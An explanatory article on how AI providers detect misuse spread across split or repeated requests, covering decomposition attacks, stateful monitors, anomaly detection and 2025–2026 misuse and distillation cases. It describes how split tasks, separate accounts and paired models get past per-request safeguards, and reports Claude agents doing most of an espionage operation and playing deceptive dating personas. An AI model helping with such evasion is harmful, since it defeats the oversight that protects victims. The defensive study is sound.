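# Detecting misuse of AI models from patterns of split or repeated requests

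## Why some misuse cannot be seen in a single request

Companies that run AI models for the public look for people who use them for fraud, hacking, weapons work or other harm, and refuse, warn or ban those they find. Many of their tools check one request at a time, along with the answer the model is about to give, and either allow or block the exchange. This works when the harm is evident in the text, but it works poorly when someone splits a dangerous task into questions that any student or engineer might ask, or sends one harmless-looking request many thousands of times, because each message then looks like ordinary use. To catch this sort of misuse, a provider has to look at many requests together, which creates problems with accuracy and other people's privacy.

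### From a user to a model

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and people reach it in two ways. Some sign in to the provider's own app, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. Others use a product that a different company has built on the model. That company has an account with the provider, and its software sends text to the provider's application programming interface (API) and receives text back. The company is called an API customer, and the people who use its product are called end users. End users may never deal with the provider.

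Anthropic's developer documentation, *Using the Messages API*, describes the interface as stateless by default, so the customer's software resends the whole conversation with every new message. (A feature now in beta lets Anthropic store the conversation instead, but the stored thread expires five minutes after its last request.) A request is one message together with all the context the model sees when it answers, and a conversation is a series of requests, each containing the ones before it. A check on the tenth message can therefore cover the first nine. It can't cover the conversation the same person had yesterday, or one they are holding in another window or under another name, because the request doesn't include those.

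Accounts correspond only roughly to people, because one person can open several and a single API customer's account can carry requests from many end users. OpenAI asks its API customers to attach a "safety identifier" to each user, a stable string such as a scrambled form of the email address, but this is optional. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* warns that if a customer leaves it out, OpenAI may be unable to penalise only the user responsible, and repeated violations can lead to restrictions on the whole organisation's access. With the identifier, OpenAI can block a single end user, though its *Safety checks* leaves it to the customer to stop that person from opening a new account.

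### Safeguards that read one request

Anthropic describes the usual layers of protection in *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). The first is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline requests for things such as malicious code or fraudulent content. Separate models called classifiers run alongside it, each of which looks for one kind of harm. Input classifiers check what the user sends and output classifiers check the reply, with checks running both before and after delivery. When a classifier flags something, Anthropic can add an instruction that steers the answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer.

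These defences have become good at stopping the attacks they were built for. Anthropic trains one family of classifiers from a "constitution", a set of written rules that allow college chemistry homework but not the synthesis of banned chemicals. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks, attacks that get round a model's safety training, from 86% to 4.4%. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the later systems described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). Against the most robust of these, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single method that reliably gets detailed answers to every target question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

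These results are impressive, but they concern requests whose own text reveals the harm. A stateless monitor judges each request or conversation alone and keeps no record of it. A stateful monitor keeps a record of earlier requests and uses it to judge new ones. A provider can attach a stateful monitor to a stateless API. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the defender a buffer of each user's past queries and answers, tied to a stable account or identifier, and lets the defender block the user once there is enough evidence. The paper presents its benchmark as the first of such defences for individual users, which suggests the research is young.

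### Requests that fit together and requests that repeat

A stateless monitor, which checks each request separately, misses two different patterns of misuse. In the first, someone splits a task into different requests and combines the answers. Researchers call the splitting decomposition and the result compositional harm, meaning that the answers together make possible something that no single answer would. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues take an example from an OpenAI threat report, in which people applied for remote jobs under false identities and used language models at each step of recruitment. Individual requests, such as for a cover letter or help with an interview question, looked ordinary.

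Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a more recent case. One actor used Claude to buy goods for Russian government and defence customers through a third country. The actor's quote requests, tender documents and supplier lookups were "individually mundane", which Anthropic found made them hard to police. But Anthropic also found briefings to the actor's director that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. A record of requests is often useful for this reason, because one explicit request can reveal the purpose of many that look ordinary.

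In the other pattern, the requests are much alike, and the harm comes from their number or from what someone uses them for. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, a February 2025 post by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues at Anthropic, gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, and the click looks the same either way.

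Anthropic's 2026 account describes a studio in China that ran a network of more than twenty dating apps, on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people. In two weeks of April 2026, these personas exchanged roughly 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 real people. The apps advertised their members as human and charged for the chats. The instructions to the model read like those of any companion or role-play product, and the deception was, in Anthropic's words, "not visible from inside any exchange". The harm came up in the model's reasoning in a small number of sampled exchanges, where users had disclosed serious illness or distress, but the replies stayed in character. Distillation campaigns, in which a rival harvests a model's answers in bulk to train its own model, follow the same pattern on a larger scale. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges in one such campaign between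 May and July 2026.

When someone splits a task into parts, a monitor has to work out the purpose from requests that may have no wording in common. Similarity between repeated requests is a clue, but many honest businesses also send the same request all day.

### Las Vegas, January 2025

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Green Beret, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the blast, which left seven people with minor injuries, according to the Associated Press' *Generative AI used to help plan Tesla Cybertruck explosion outside Trump hotel* (2025). Six days later the police showed reporters some of what he had asked ChatGPT. CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say* reports that Sheriff Kevin McMahill called it the first incident he knew of on US soil in which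 someone had used ChatGPT to help build a particular device.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues open their paper with this case as an example of a harmful task broken into queries that look benign. They quote the milder questions, such as whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. The fuller list that police gave, reported in KTNV's *Investigators* (2025), fits that description less well. Livelsberger also asked how much explosive he would need and how fireworks compare with TNT, and either question alone would have given a monitor some grounds for suspicion. Only the full set could show that the man asking about explosives was also asking about ammunition and how to make a purchase without identifying himself.

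Livelsberger's questions would have been easy to collect. He asked them the day before he rented the truck, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025), and over about an hour, according to TechSpot. No one would have had to connect distant accounts or search through months of records. The hard part would have been judging whether the questions pointed to misuse, because a recreational shooter might ask several of them too.

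It is also unclear how much the model helped. OpenAI said that ChatGPT gave information already public on the internet and added warnings. If so, the uplift, meaning what a person can do with the model that they could not do with other available tools, may have been small. The police report of November 2025, summarised in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Report urges changes after Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas* (2025), says only that he planned the attack in advance and used generative AI to help. Asked whether an agency could have flagged the prompts, McMahill said he did not believe that capability existed. His answer does not settle whether OpenAI could have noticed them.

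### The espionage campaign of 2025

The other case, described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), had many more pieces. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it judges to be sponsored by the Chinese state, using its programming agent Claude Code to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the attempts succeeded. The attackers' software divided each intrusion into small technical jobs, gave these to separate instances of Claude and kept the overall plan outside the model. Each job "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The operators also claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

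A single request in this operation might ask for a scan of a system or a check that a login works. Security staff send requests like that every day, with the owner's permission. The set looked nothing like a day's work for a security firm. It contained the same sequence of jobs against many unrelated targets, with stolen data at the end of it, and at the peak a pace that no human team could match: thousands of requests, often several per second. (In its public summary Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second", and corrected the figure a day later.)

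How Anthropic found the group is less clear than later accounts suggest. The company says it detected the attack because the activity was sustained. It then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it identified them. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) write in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions. Anthropic does not say that this is how it first detected the attack, though it is hard to see how anyone could map such an operation without linking sessions. By September 2026, the company had reported that the group's way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals.

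The 2026 paper also measures this blind spot by testing a stateless monitor on hacking exercises in two forms, with the same instructions each time. When the attacker split the task but kept all the pieces in one context, the monitor caught essentially every attempt, with a modest rate of false alarms. When the pieces ran in separate contexts, as if from different accounts, it caught about 20%. The judge model, the language model that decides whether material indicates misuse, was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025. A stronger judge would probably detect more from each fragment, but it still could not use evidence from fragments it was not shown.

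### Counting a monitor's mistakes

Figures like that 20% need definitions. Suppose a provider reviews 10,000 accounts, of which 100 are actually misusing the model, and the monitor flags 179. The counts below are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 accounts, of which 100 are misusing the model and 9,900 are harmless. If it flags 80 of the 100, its recall, the share of real misuse it catches, is 80%. If it also flags 99 of the harmless accounts, its false positive rate, the share of harmless accounts it wrongly flags, is 1%. Its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are real misuse, is then 80 of 179, or about 45%. More than half of the flagged accounts are harmless despite the low false positive rate, because precision also depends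 on the base rate, which is how common misuse is to begin with.

The table counts accounts, but it could also have counted requests, conversations or campaigns. A campaign is all the requests that serve one misuse objective, whichever accounts send them. A single study may use more than one unit. In their 2026 paper, Brown and colleagues count a campaign as caught if the monitor blocks any of its harmful requests, and they measure false positives as the share of harmless conversations that include a refusal. Both choices are sensible, but a reader cannot calculate precision from the two rates without also knowing how many campaigns and conversations there were.

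Besides choosing what to count, a provider must decide which requests a monitor should assess together. This set, the unit of accumulation, may be a conversation, an account or a cluster of accounts. The wider it is, the more the provider needs linkage, which is evidence that the requests come from the same person or group. Some judgements will be wrong whichever unit the provider chooses. In the invented example, the mistakes affect 99 harmless account holders and anyone harmed by the 20 misusers the monitor missed. When the account belongs to an API customer, mistakes may affect every other user of its product. Deciding who should bear the harm from these mistakes, and how much of it, is as much a part of the design as choosing the model.

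## Harm that arises only when answers are combined

Someone who wants to sell fake concert tickets might ask a model what security features tickets carry, how to print images at home, how to photograph goods for an online listing and which marketplaces handle resale. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show how little the parts of one task may have in common. A model has no good reason to refuse any of the four questions. The harm is compositional if the answers together make the fraud possible.

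### What counts as compositional harm

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao et al., 2026) turns this idea into conditions that a researcher can check. The service must refuse a direct request for the whole task. The attacker's own model must be unable to do the task without the service, but able to split it into two or more requests. A stateless classifier should allow each request when given that request alone, from an account with nothing suspicious about it. The combined answers must be enough to finish the task, but no single answer can be enough by itself.

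These conditions exclude tasks that the attacker could have done without the model and tasks that a better check on single requests would have caught. Real incidents rarely meet all the conditions. Livelsberger asked some questions that were suspicious on their own, and he may not have needed the model. The scans and login checks of the 2025 espionage campaign fit better, though the operators also lied about who they were, which is a different tactic from splitting a task across requests.

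*Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls someone who attempts a jailbreak a security adversary. The attempt succeeds only if the model produces the prohibited output. The same holds for a conversation that escalates, where the user starts with something innocent and moves in small steps until the model gives a plainly harmful answer that it would have refused at the outset. The paper contrasts both with attacks by an inferential adversary, who wants to learn something and doesn't care whether any one answer contains it. A perfect output filter would stop jailbreaks and escalating conversations, but it would let through every part of a well-split task.

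Even when a model sees all the parts of a harmful aim, it often fails to respond safely. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested 15 models on 100 harmful aims, comparing cases where the aim was stated in one place in a long text with cases where the model had to piece it together. In a small mixed category, the models responded safely 94.9% of the time when the aim was stated in one place and 36.8% of the time when they had to infer it. The rate of safe responses to inferred aims was 32.6% for cybercrime and 62.0% in the best category. A monitor that collects the right requests therefore still has to draw the right conclusion from them.

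### Four people with the same questions

Suppose four people each ask the model all the ticket questions. A criminology student is writing an essay on fraud, a novelist is writing a forger character who has to be convincing, a security tester is checking for a venue how easily people could copy its tickets, and a fraudster plans to sell copies. The model gives all four the same complete set of answers.

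The formal definition cannot tell these four people apart. Sun and colleagues count a task as complete once one party has collected every necessary piece, and all four have, so a novelist who researches her forger character thoroughly counts as a successful attacker. The harmless users in that study send matched benign requests, which ask for the same things a misuser needs, but the study is set up so that none of them collects a full set.

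The definition identifies a capability, and whether having it is harmful depends on the subject. Glukhov and colleagues write of "impermissible" knowledge, as if the information itself were harmful. That is reasonable for weapons that could kill thousands, because even an honest novelist might publish the method or lose her notes, and one such mistake would do so much harm that a provider can justify refusing the complete set of answers to everyone. With ticket fraud, the information does no damage when the student, the novelist or the tester has it, and the harm begins only when someone sells a fake. Intent matters because it makes such a sale likely, but a provider cannot observe intent directly.

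Evidence of use is sometimes visible, as when Anthropic found the briefings in the trade-controls case. A request to write the sales listing for a stack of copied tickets would be similar evidence here. The tester is the hardest of the four to recognise, because she may do everything the fraudster does except sell the tickets. The venue's permission sets her apart, but it exists outside the conversation.

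### The same problem in databases and state secrets

Database researchers faced a version of this problem in the 1970s, when they studied how an organisation such as a census office could answer statistical questions without revealing any one person's record. *Secure Databases* (Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, 1979) describes an imaginary database of nine political donors that gives out only group totals. Donors in the sugar business gave $120,000, and donors in the Northeast gave $90,000. Each group has three members, and two donors belong to both. Subtracting one total from the other cancels out those two donors' gifts and shows that the remaining sugar donor gave $30,000 more than the remaining north-eastern one. Anyone who knows that the north-eastern donor gave $60,000 can then work out that the sugar donor gave $90,000. Even without knowing any gift beforehand, a user can work out all nine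 from the twelve totals the database offers.

Dobkin and colleagues describe the problem using one set for what the user knows, which grows with every answer, and another for what the user must not know. The database fails as soon as the sets overlap, so whether a query is safe to answer depends on what the user has already learnt. Ordinary access rules, which set in advance who may open which file, don't account for that history.

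They also found a case in which a defender can be sure that a user won't learn a new value. Suppose each query returns the total of k records, any two queries share at most r records, and the user knows l values beforehand. The user then needs at least 1 + (k − l − 1)/r queries to learn a new value. If each total covers ten records, any two queries share at most one, and the user knows no values beforehand, the minimum is ten queries, so a system that allows only nine is safe. The provider of a language model can't calculate such a limit, because it can't list what its users already know or every combination of sentences that would together explain how to make a weapon.

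*NCSC Technical Report*, a 1990s guide by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center, divides the problem further into inference and aggregation. Inference means deducing sensitive facts from ones the user is allowed to see. Aggregation means that a collection is more sensitive than any single item in it. The collection may link different things, such as an employee's name and a salary figure, or it may hold a great many records of one type. These cases closely resemble split and repeated requests. The guide also observes that the information leaks because of what it means, without anyone breaking a security mechanism, which is how decomposition differs from a jailbreak. One obvious remedy was to keep a history of each user's queries, but according to lecture slides from the University of Waterloo, this takes a lot of resources and "fails for colluding users".

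Governments have used similar reasoning to keep documents secret. David Pozen's 2005 Note in the Yale Law Journal traces what American lawyers call the mosaic theory, the idea that pieces of information with little value alone can reveal something important when an adversary combines them. US agencies relied on it to refuse requests under the Freedom of Information Act, and did so more aggressively after the attacks of September 2001. Pozen thought the theory essentially valid but objected that agencies applied it in ways nobody could falsify. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, likewise calls it uncontroversial as a fact about the world and notes that people usually offer it as an argument. AI providers risk applying it in the same unfalsifiable way, because almost any question could be a piece of some dangerous project. A provider that restricts harmless questions on this ground ought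 to show that the answers do combine and that the combination would help such a project.

### From secrets to language models

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, applied the argument to language models under the name "mosaic prompts". Their example is ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Many of its functions are ordinary code, and a user who knows how they fit together could ask for each in a separate conversation. They concluded that better content filters would not solve the problem and providers should borrow from computer security, where defenders control access and monitor users.

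Their 2025 paper adds a way to measure the damage. It compares how confident an attacker's model is in the correct answer to a prohibited question before and after it questions the target model. If p is the probability it gives to the correct answer, then

impermissible information leakage = p after × log(p after ÷ p before)

The logarithm measures how much the attacker's confidence has grown, and the first factor gives more weight to cases where the attacker ends up fairly sure. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 scores about 1.98. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 is also ninefold but scores only 0.02, because the attacker is still very unsure.

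Glukhov and colleagues tested question splitting on 744 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and hacking, all of which safety filters had flagged. They had small open models question much larger ones protected by several filters. On average, splitting the questions extracted more information than PAIR, an automated jailbreak. They also warn that leaks can add up even when each answer is limited separately. If no answer may leak more than 0.1, twenty answers can leak up to 2 in the simplest case, and possibly more if the answers depend on one another. Any defence strict enough to enforce such a limit also restricts what honest users can learn, especially when they want to know the same things as the attacker.

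*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that the harmful part of a task can be done entirely outside the provider's model. Its 300 programming tasks each called for working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus could write good code but refused to add the flaw, while Llama 2 70B would add the flaw but usually could not write the code. When the two were combined, Opus wrote sound code, which no filter should have stopped, and Llama then added the flaw. The pair succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model managed much more than 3% alone.

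The gain depended heavily on the weaker model. Mistral 7B, another small open model, already succeeded in 24% of cases alone, and working with Opus roughly doubled that. GPT-4 graded the results, and all these models are now old, but newer models show the same effect. In a 2026 paper on distributed attacks, Brown and colleagues gave hard security exercises to gpt-oss-120b, an open model that solved none of them alone. It solved 36.7 to 40.0% when it could hand parts of the work to GPT-5.2 agents that never saw the whole task.

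### Whether better models make it worse

If the danger comes from combining good answers, models that give better answers might increase it. Liao and colleagues prove a limited result of this kind. They also built a tool for finding related questions across conversations.

Imagine that someone asks a model k permitted questions and combines the answers, either by hand or with another model. Let R be the probability that the combination is something forbidden. Let R* be the same probability if the answers came from the reference distribution, meaning the pattern of answers implicit in the training data, which an ideal model with unlimited data and capacity would reproduce. The excess loss, Δ, measures how much worse the real model predicts those reference answers than the ideal one would, averaged over permitted questions. Then

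|R − R*| ≤ √(kΔ/2)

Δ is an average distance between the real model's probability distribution and the ideal model's. The distances over k independent answers add up to kΔ, and combining the answers cannot increase that total. Pinsker's inequality then gives a limit, based on the total, on how much the probability of any event, including the forbidden one, can differ between the two models.

With five questions and an excess loss of 0.004, the right-hand side is √(5 × 0.004 ÷ 2), or 0.1. If the risk latent in the training data is 30%, the real model's risk lies between 20% and 40%. If a larger model reduces the excess loss to 0.001, the margin shrinks to 0.05, and the risk lies between 25% and 35%.

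The bound does not prove that risk rises with scale. In the example, risk could have fallen from 38% to 27% without breaking it. If the training data holds none of the ingredients, R* is close to zero, and a good model's risk stays close to R*. The bound is also hard to apply in practice because the loss covers whole answers, so small errors on each word add up. An excess of 0.01 per token (a word or part of a word) comes to 2 over an answer of 200 tokens, and five such answers give a margin of more than 2. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the bound then rules nothing out. It helps explain how harmless-looking competence could turn into risk, but using it to estimate the risk of a particular product would be a mistake.

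Liao and colleagues had one model split each of 600 harmful aims into five neutral questions and then combine the answers. They changed only the model that answered the questions. Within the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, larger models' answers tended to be more useful to a misuser once combined. Differences between families also depended on refusals. DeepSeek-Chat flatly refused 11% of the questions, and its combined answers were comparatively less harmful. GPT-5.2 flatly refused under 2% but partly refused 19%, and what it did supply often still helped with the harmful aim. Other language models judged all of these results, and Liao and colleagues say that experts would have to check them before anyone drew conclusions about real-world harm.

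### Whether the pieces are available anyway

The usual objection is that every piece is already in a library or a search engine, so a misuser loses nothing if the model refuses. Answering it requires measuring uplift, which Brown and colleagues define in their 2025 benchmark paper as the attacker's success rate with the strong model's help minus the success rate of a weak model that will answer anything. They concede much of the objection, since web searches and unaligned open models are enough to solve most of the tasks in earlier safety tests.

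Brown and colleagues designed their own test, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD), to isolate the tasks for which those tools are not enough. They used GPT-4.1 to rewrite questions from an existing test of hazardous knowledge into 4,800 questions that were more dangerous. They kept the 4,042 whose answers three capable models agreed on, then narrowed these to the 1,227 that safety-trained Claude models refused. Finally, they discarded any question that weak models could answer with some consistency. This left fifty biology questions, about 1% of the original number, and some on cybersecurity.

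Splitting the biology questions made the most difference for the models that refused most often. The figures below are the shares of questions that models from 2024 and 2025 answered correctly.

| Model | Asked directly | Asked in parts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 45.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 41.6% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 79.3% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 82.0% |

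The jump from 3.0% to 41.6% overstates the uplift. Refusals count as wrong answers, so a model that refuses nearly everything scores below random guessing. If the questions kept the four options of the test they came from, guessing would score 25%, and the weak model was close to that. Measured from about 25%, the gain is closer to 17 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 20 for GPT-5. This is still a real improvement, but it was measured on fifty questions whose answers no human expert confirmed.

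Brown and colleagues also tested whether splitting itself helps solve hard problems. When they split questions that GPT-4.1 would answer directly, accuracy fell, because information is lost when a weak model writes the sub-questions and reassembles the replies. The attacker therefore gives up some accuracy to avoid refusal, and the gains on BSD must come from what the strong model contributes.

The most similar study from 2026, *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026), uses different tasks and much newer models. It introduces DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful jobs for AI agents with access to databases, file stores and messaging systems. The jobs include data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records. Six of the seven agents, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88.3 to 96.4% of the jobs when given them whole. When the same jobs arrived in parts,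 with the conversation cleared each time, the six refused only 5.5 to 16.6%. They fully completed at most 2.8% of the whole jobs and 42.7 to 68.3% of the split ones. Most of the remaining failures came from mistakes in carrying out the work. The two newest closed models finished fewer split jobs than some smaller ones, which the paper attributes to overthinking rather than caution.

Composition accounts for only part of that drop in refusals. The procedure that split the jobs also kept incriminating details out of individual instructions, which is closer to concealment. Still, three safety classifiers judged about 97% of the parts harmless, so better screening of single instructions would probably not have eliminated the drop.

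DecompBench also shows how much the uplift depends on the comparison. To stand in for the attacker's own tools, Kothamasu and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, with its refusals removed. It completed none of the jobs. Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model with fairly weak safety training, completed 15.7% of the jobs when given them whole. GLM-5.3, another of the agents, is far more capable, and anyone can download it. Someone who removed its refusals might have no reason to split requests, but the study did not test this. None of these experiments measured what a determined person could do with a search engine and a few days.

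The objection holds for many tasks. Of the 1,227 questions that Claude refused when BSD was being built, only about one in 25 was too hard for the weak models. For the rest, an attacker could have used a weak model instead, so a monitor that caught the split requests would have prevented little. The case for monitoring how requests combine is strongest for the few tasks that are both dangerous and too hard for freely available models, and that group changes whenever someone releases a better open model.

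## Unusual and repeated requests

Providers also watch for signs of possible misuse such as a sudden change in an account's traffic or a series of nearly identical requests. Software can find these signs with little computation by counting and comparing requests. This requires much less understanding of content than judging whether several answers combine into something harmful, but the signs are easy to misread.

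### Three kinds of anomaly

Anomaly detection is the search for data that differs from what is expected. *Anomaly detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009) surveys the field and divides anomalies into three kinds: point, contextual and collective. Its examples include banks looking for anomalies in card payments and security teams looking for them in network traffic. A chatbot provider can find all three kinds in its own records.

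A point anomaly is a single item unlike the rest. If a garden centre runs a chatbot to answer questions about plants, a request to write a program that scans a company's network would be a point anomaly.

A contextual anomaly is unusual only in its setting. For example, a request for help with a Portuguese tax form at three in the morning isn't strange in itself, but it would be strange from a Norwegian primary school whose previous requests were all in Norwegian and sent during lessons. To detect this, the monitor needs a record of what is normal for that account.

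A collective anomaly is a set of items that is unusual as a set, even if each item is ordinary. For example, every heartbeat includes a low reading on a heart trace, but a long run of low readings is a bad sign. Similarly, fifty thousand clicks on an advertisement suggest a click farm, even if each click looks ordinary.

Requests repeated on a large scale usually form a collective anomaly, but the parts of a split task may not. For example, four questions about concert tickets are hardly more unusual together than separately.

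### Why unusual does not mean harmful

Security software often looks for signatures, which are stored patterns from previously studied attacks. An AI provider can use the wording of a known jailbreak as a signature. An analyst can see from a match exactly which pattern appeared, but this method misses attacks that nobody has recorded. Anomaly detection can catch a new attack, though the analyst learns only that something is unusual. Neither method identifies the user's intent, which a person or a judge model has to infer by reading the requests.

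The idea of finding intruders by their unusual behaviour owes much to Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). She proposed a system that would build a statistical profile of how each person normally used a computer and raise an alarm when new activity departed from that profile. Denning hypothesised that anyone exploiting a system's weaknesses has to use it abnormally. Someone guessing passwords, for example, produces far more failed logins than an honest user. The hypothesis is weaker for chatbots, because a fraudster who wants a convincing letter can use the product as its makers intended.

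In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why so few organisations used the anomaly detectors that researchers were building for computer networks. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble its training examples than at finding meaningful novelty. Network traffic also varies so much that "normal" is hard to define, and every false alarm takes an analyst's time. Even when a detector correctly flags new activity, a person still has to work out whether it is an attack, a problem they called the semantic gap.

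Suppose a small museum normally sends a chatbot provider about twenty requests a day. One night its account sends 40,000 because a curator is translating the whole catalogue into French. On the same night, a fraudster asks for a polite letter telling a building firm's customers that the firm has changed its bank account. Many real firms need such a letter, but this one will be sent with the fraudster's account number.

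An anomaly detector mistakenly flags the museum and misses the letter, and signatures match neither. A judge model could clear the museum after reading a handful of catalogue entries, but it would find no evidence of misuse in the letter. An anomaly is therefore a reasonable basis for deciding which accounts someone should review first, but a poor reason to ban an account.

### How a monitor measures repetition

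Repetition is a narrower sign than unusualness and in one respect its opposite. A common type of anomaly detector measures the distance from each item to its nearest neighbours and flags items that are too far away, whereas a repetition detector uses the same measurement to flag items that are too close.

The monitor turns each request into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that similar texts get similar lists. It then measures the distance from the new request to every earlier one in its record of the account and averages the distances to the nearest few. If the average falls below a threshold, the monitor flags the request. If it flags too many of an account's requests, it flags the account.

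Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. Suppose a user asks the model to rewrite a review of a kettle, and the embedding of that request is (3, 4). An earlier request at (9, 12) is 6 away in one direction and 8 in the other, so by Pythagoras' theorem the distance between them is √(6² + 8²), or 10. The monitor averages the distances to the three nearest earlier requests and compares the result with a threshold of 0.5. The table shows the outcome for the same request in two accounts with different histories.

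| | Distances to earlier requests | Average of nearest three | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 10 | 0.2 | Flagged |
| Account B | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 6 | Not flagged |

Account A has sent three requests about almost the same review, while account B has asked about other things. The repetition doesn't show whether the reviews are fake, and account A may belong to a shop assistant who is struggling to get the tone right. A provider can also compare requests between accounts, for instance to find variants of one jailbreak.

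Each request in a long chat contains the ones before it, so a monitor that embeds all of the text would score successive requests as nearly identical and flag most of them. A travel agent's chatbot may also send the same two pages of standing instructions with every customer's question, which makes all its traffic look alike. Embedding only the latest message avoids both problems but may miss a campaign that repeats only its instructions. A provider has to decide which parts of a request to compare, and the right choice may depend on the kind of misuse.

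### From image classifiers to model copying

Researchers developed this method for image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. Someone trying to fool a classifier without access to its inner workings can send a picture, alter it slightly, see whether the label changes, and repeat this thousands of times. The long run of near-copies looks suspicious, even though the picture that finally works may look innocent.

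In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed storing each user's recent queries and measuring the average distance from each new query to the 50 nearest stored ones. They trained a neural network to encode pictures so that slightly altered copies stayed close to the original. The provider could then store the short encodings instead of the pictures, which saved space and reduced the privacy risk.

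Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of their training pictures if those arrived in random order. At that rate, an honest account that sent 10,000 unrelated pictures would trigger about ten flags by chance. They accept that a real service might need a lower rate.

They then ran two standard attacks against the detector. One took about 325,200 queries on average and triggered 6,377 detections, and the other took 14,720 and triggered 288. Both rates are about one detection every 51 queries, the most the design allows, because the detector needs 50 earlier queries for comparison and empties its record after each detection.

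Both attacks nevertheless succeeded every time, because the test counted detections without stopping the attacker. The defence depends on the provider closing the account at each detection. An attacker would then need hundreds or thousands of accounts to produce a single picture, and Chen and colleagues assume that opening each one takes money or effort. When they disguised the queries in the longer attack, the attack still triggered at least a hundred detections on average.

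*Blacklight* (2020) criticises emptying the record after each detection. A detector that does this catches only about one in 51 of an attack's queries, by the figures above, and a persistent attacker with several accounts can carry on. *Blacklight*'s detector compares compact fingerprints of the images, which is faster, and rejects every query that matches. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), defences like this cut the success rate of the best attacks to as low as 0%. In another 2023 paper, however, the same team found that attackers who adapted could still defeat these defences, and concluded that such defences were not yet secure.

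Related work dealt with people who query a model to copy it. Mika Juuti and colleagues' *PRADA* (2019) examines the distribution of distances between one client's queries. The distances between ordinary pictures tend to follow a bell curve, but the artificial queries that copiers used at the time distorted that curve.

Someone copying a language model wants answers to many different questions, so their requests may share a structure and a purpose but differ in most of their words. A detector that looks only for near-identical text could miss many of these requests.

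### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Distillation means training one model on another's answers, and developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It counted over 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a keen programmer could easily reach. A limit on total use per account that was low enough to catch much of this activity would also have caught many honest customers.

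Anthropic noticed the traffic from the volume, structure and focus of the prompts. One example prompt tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and deliver insights based on real data and transparent reasoning. Anyone might write such a prompt, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, and all of them were aimed at the same narrow ability. The content also closely matched what a developer would want for training a model.

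DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest of the three, at over 150,000 exchanges, and showed the clearest coordination. Its accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times, as if someone were spreading one job evenly across them. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types and reached Claude by several routes, which made the accounts harder to recognise as a single operation. MiniMax made over 13 million exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Unrelated accounts rarely switch together like this, although honest customers also move to new models.

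These patterns suggest that someone is harvesting answers, but they don't show who. To identify the companies, Anthropic relied on internet addresses, technical details attached to the requests, and sometimes reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. In Moonshot's case, it matched request details to the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the matches.

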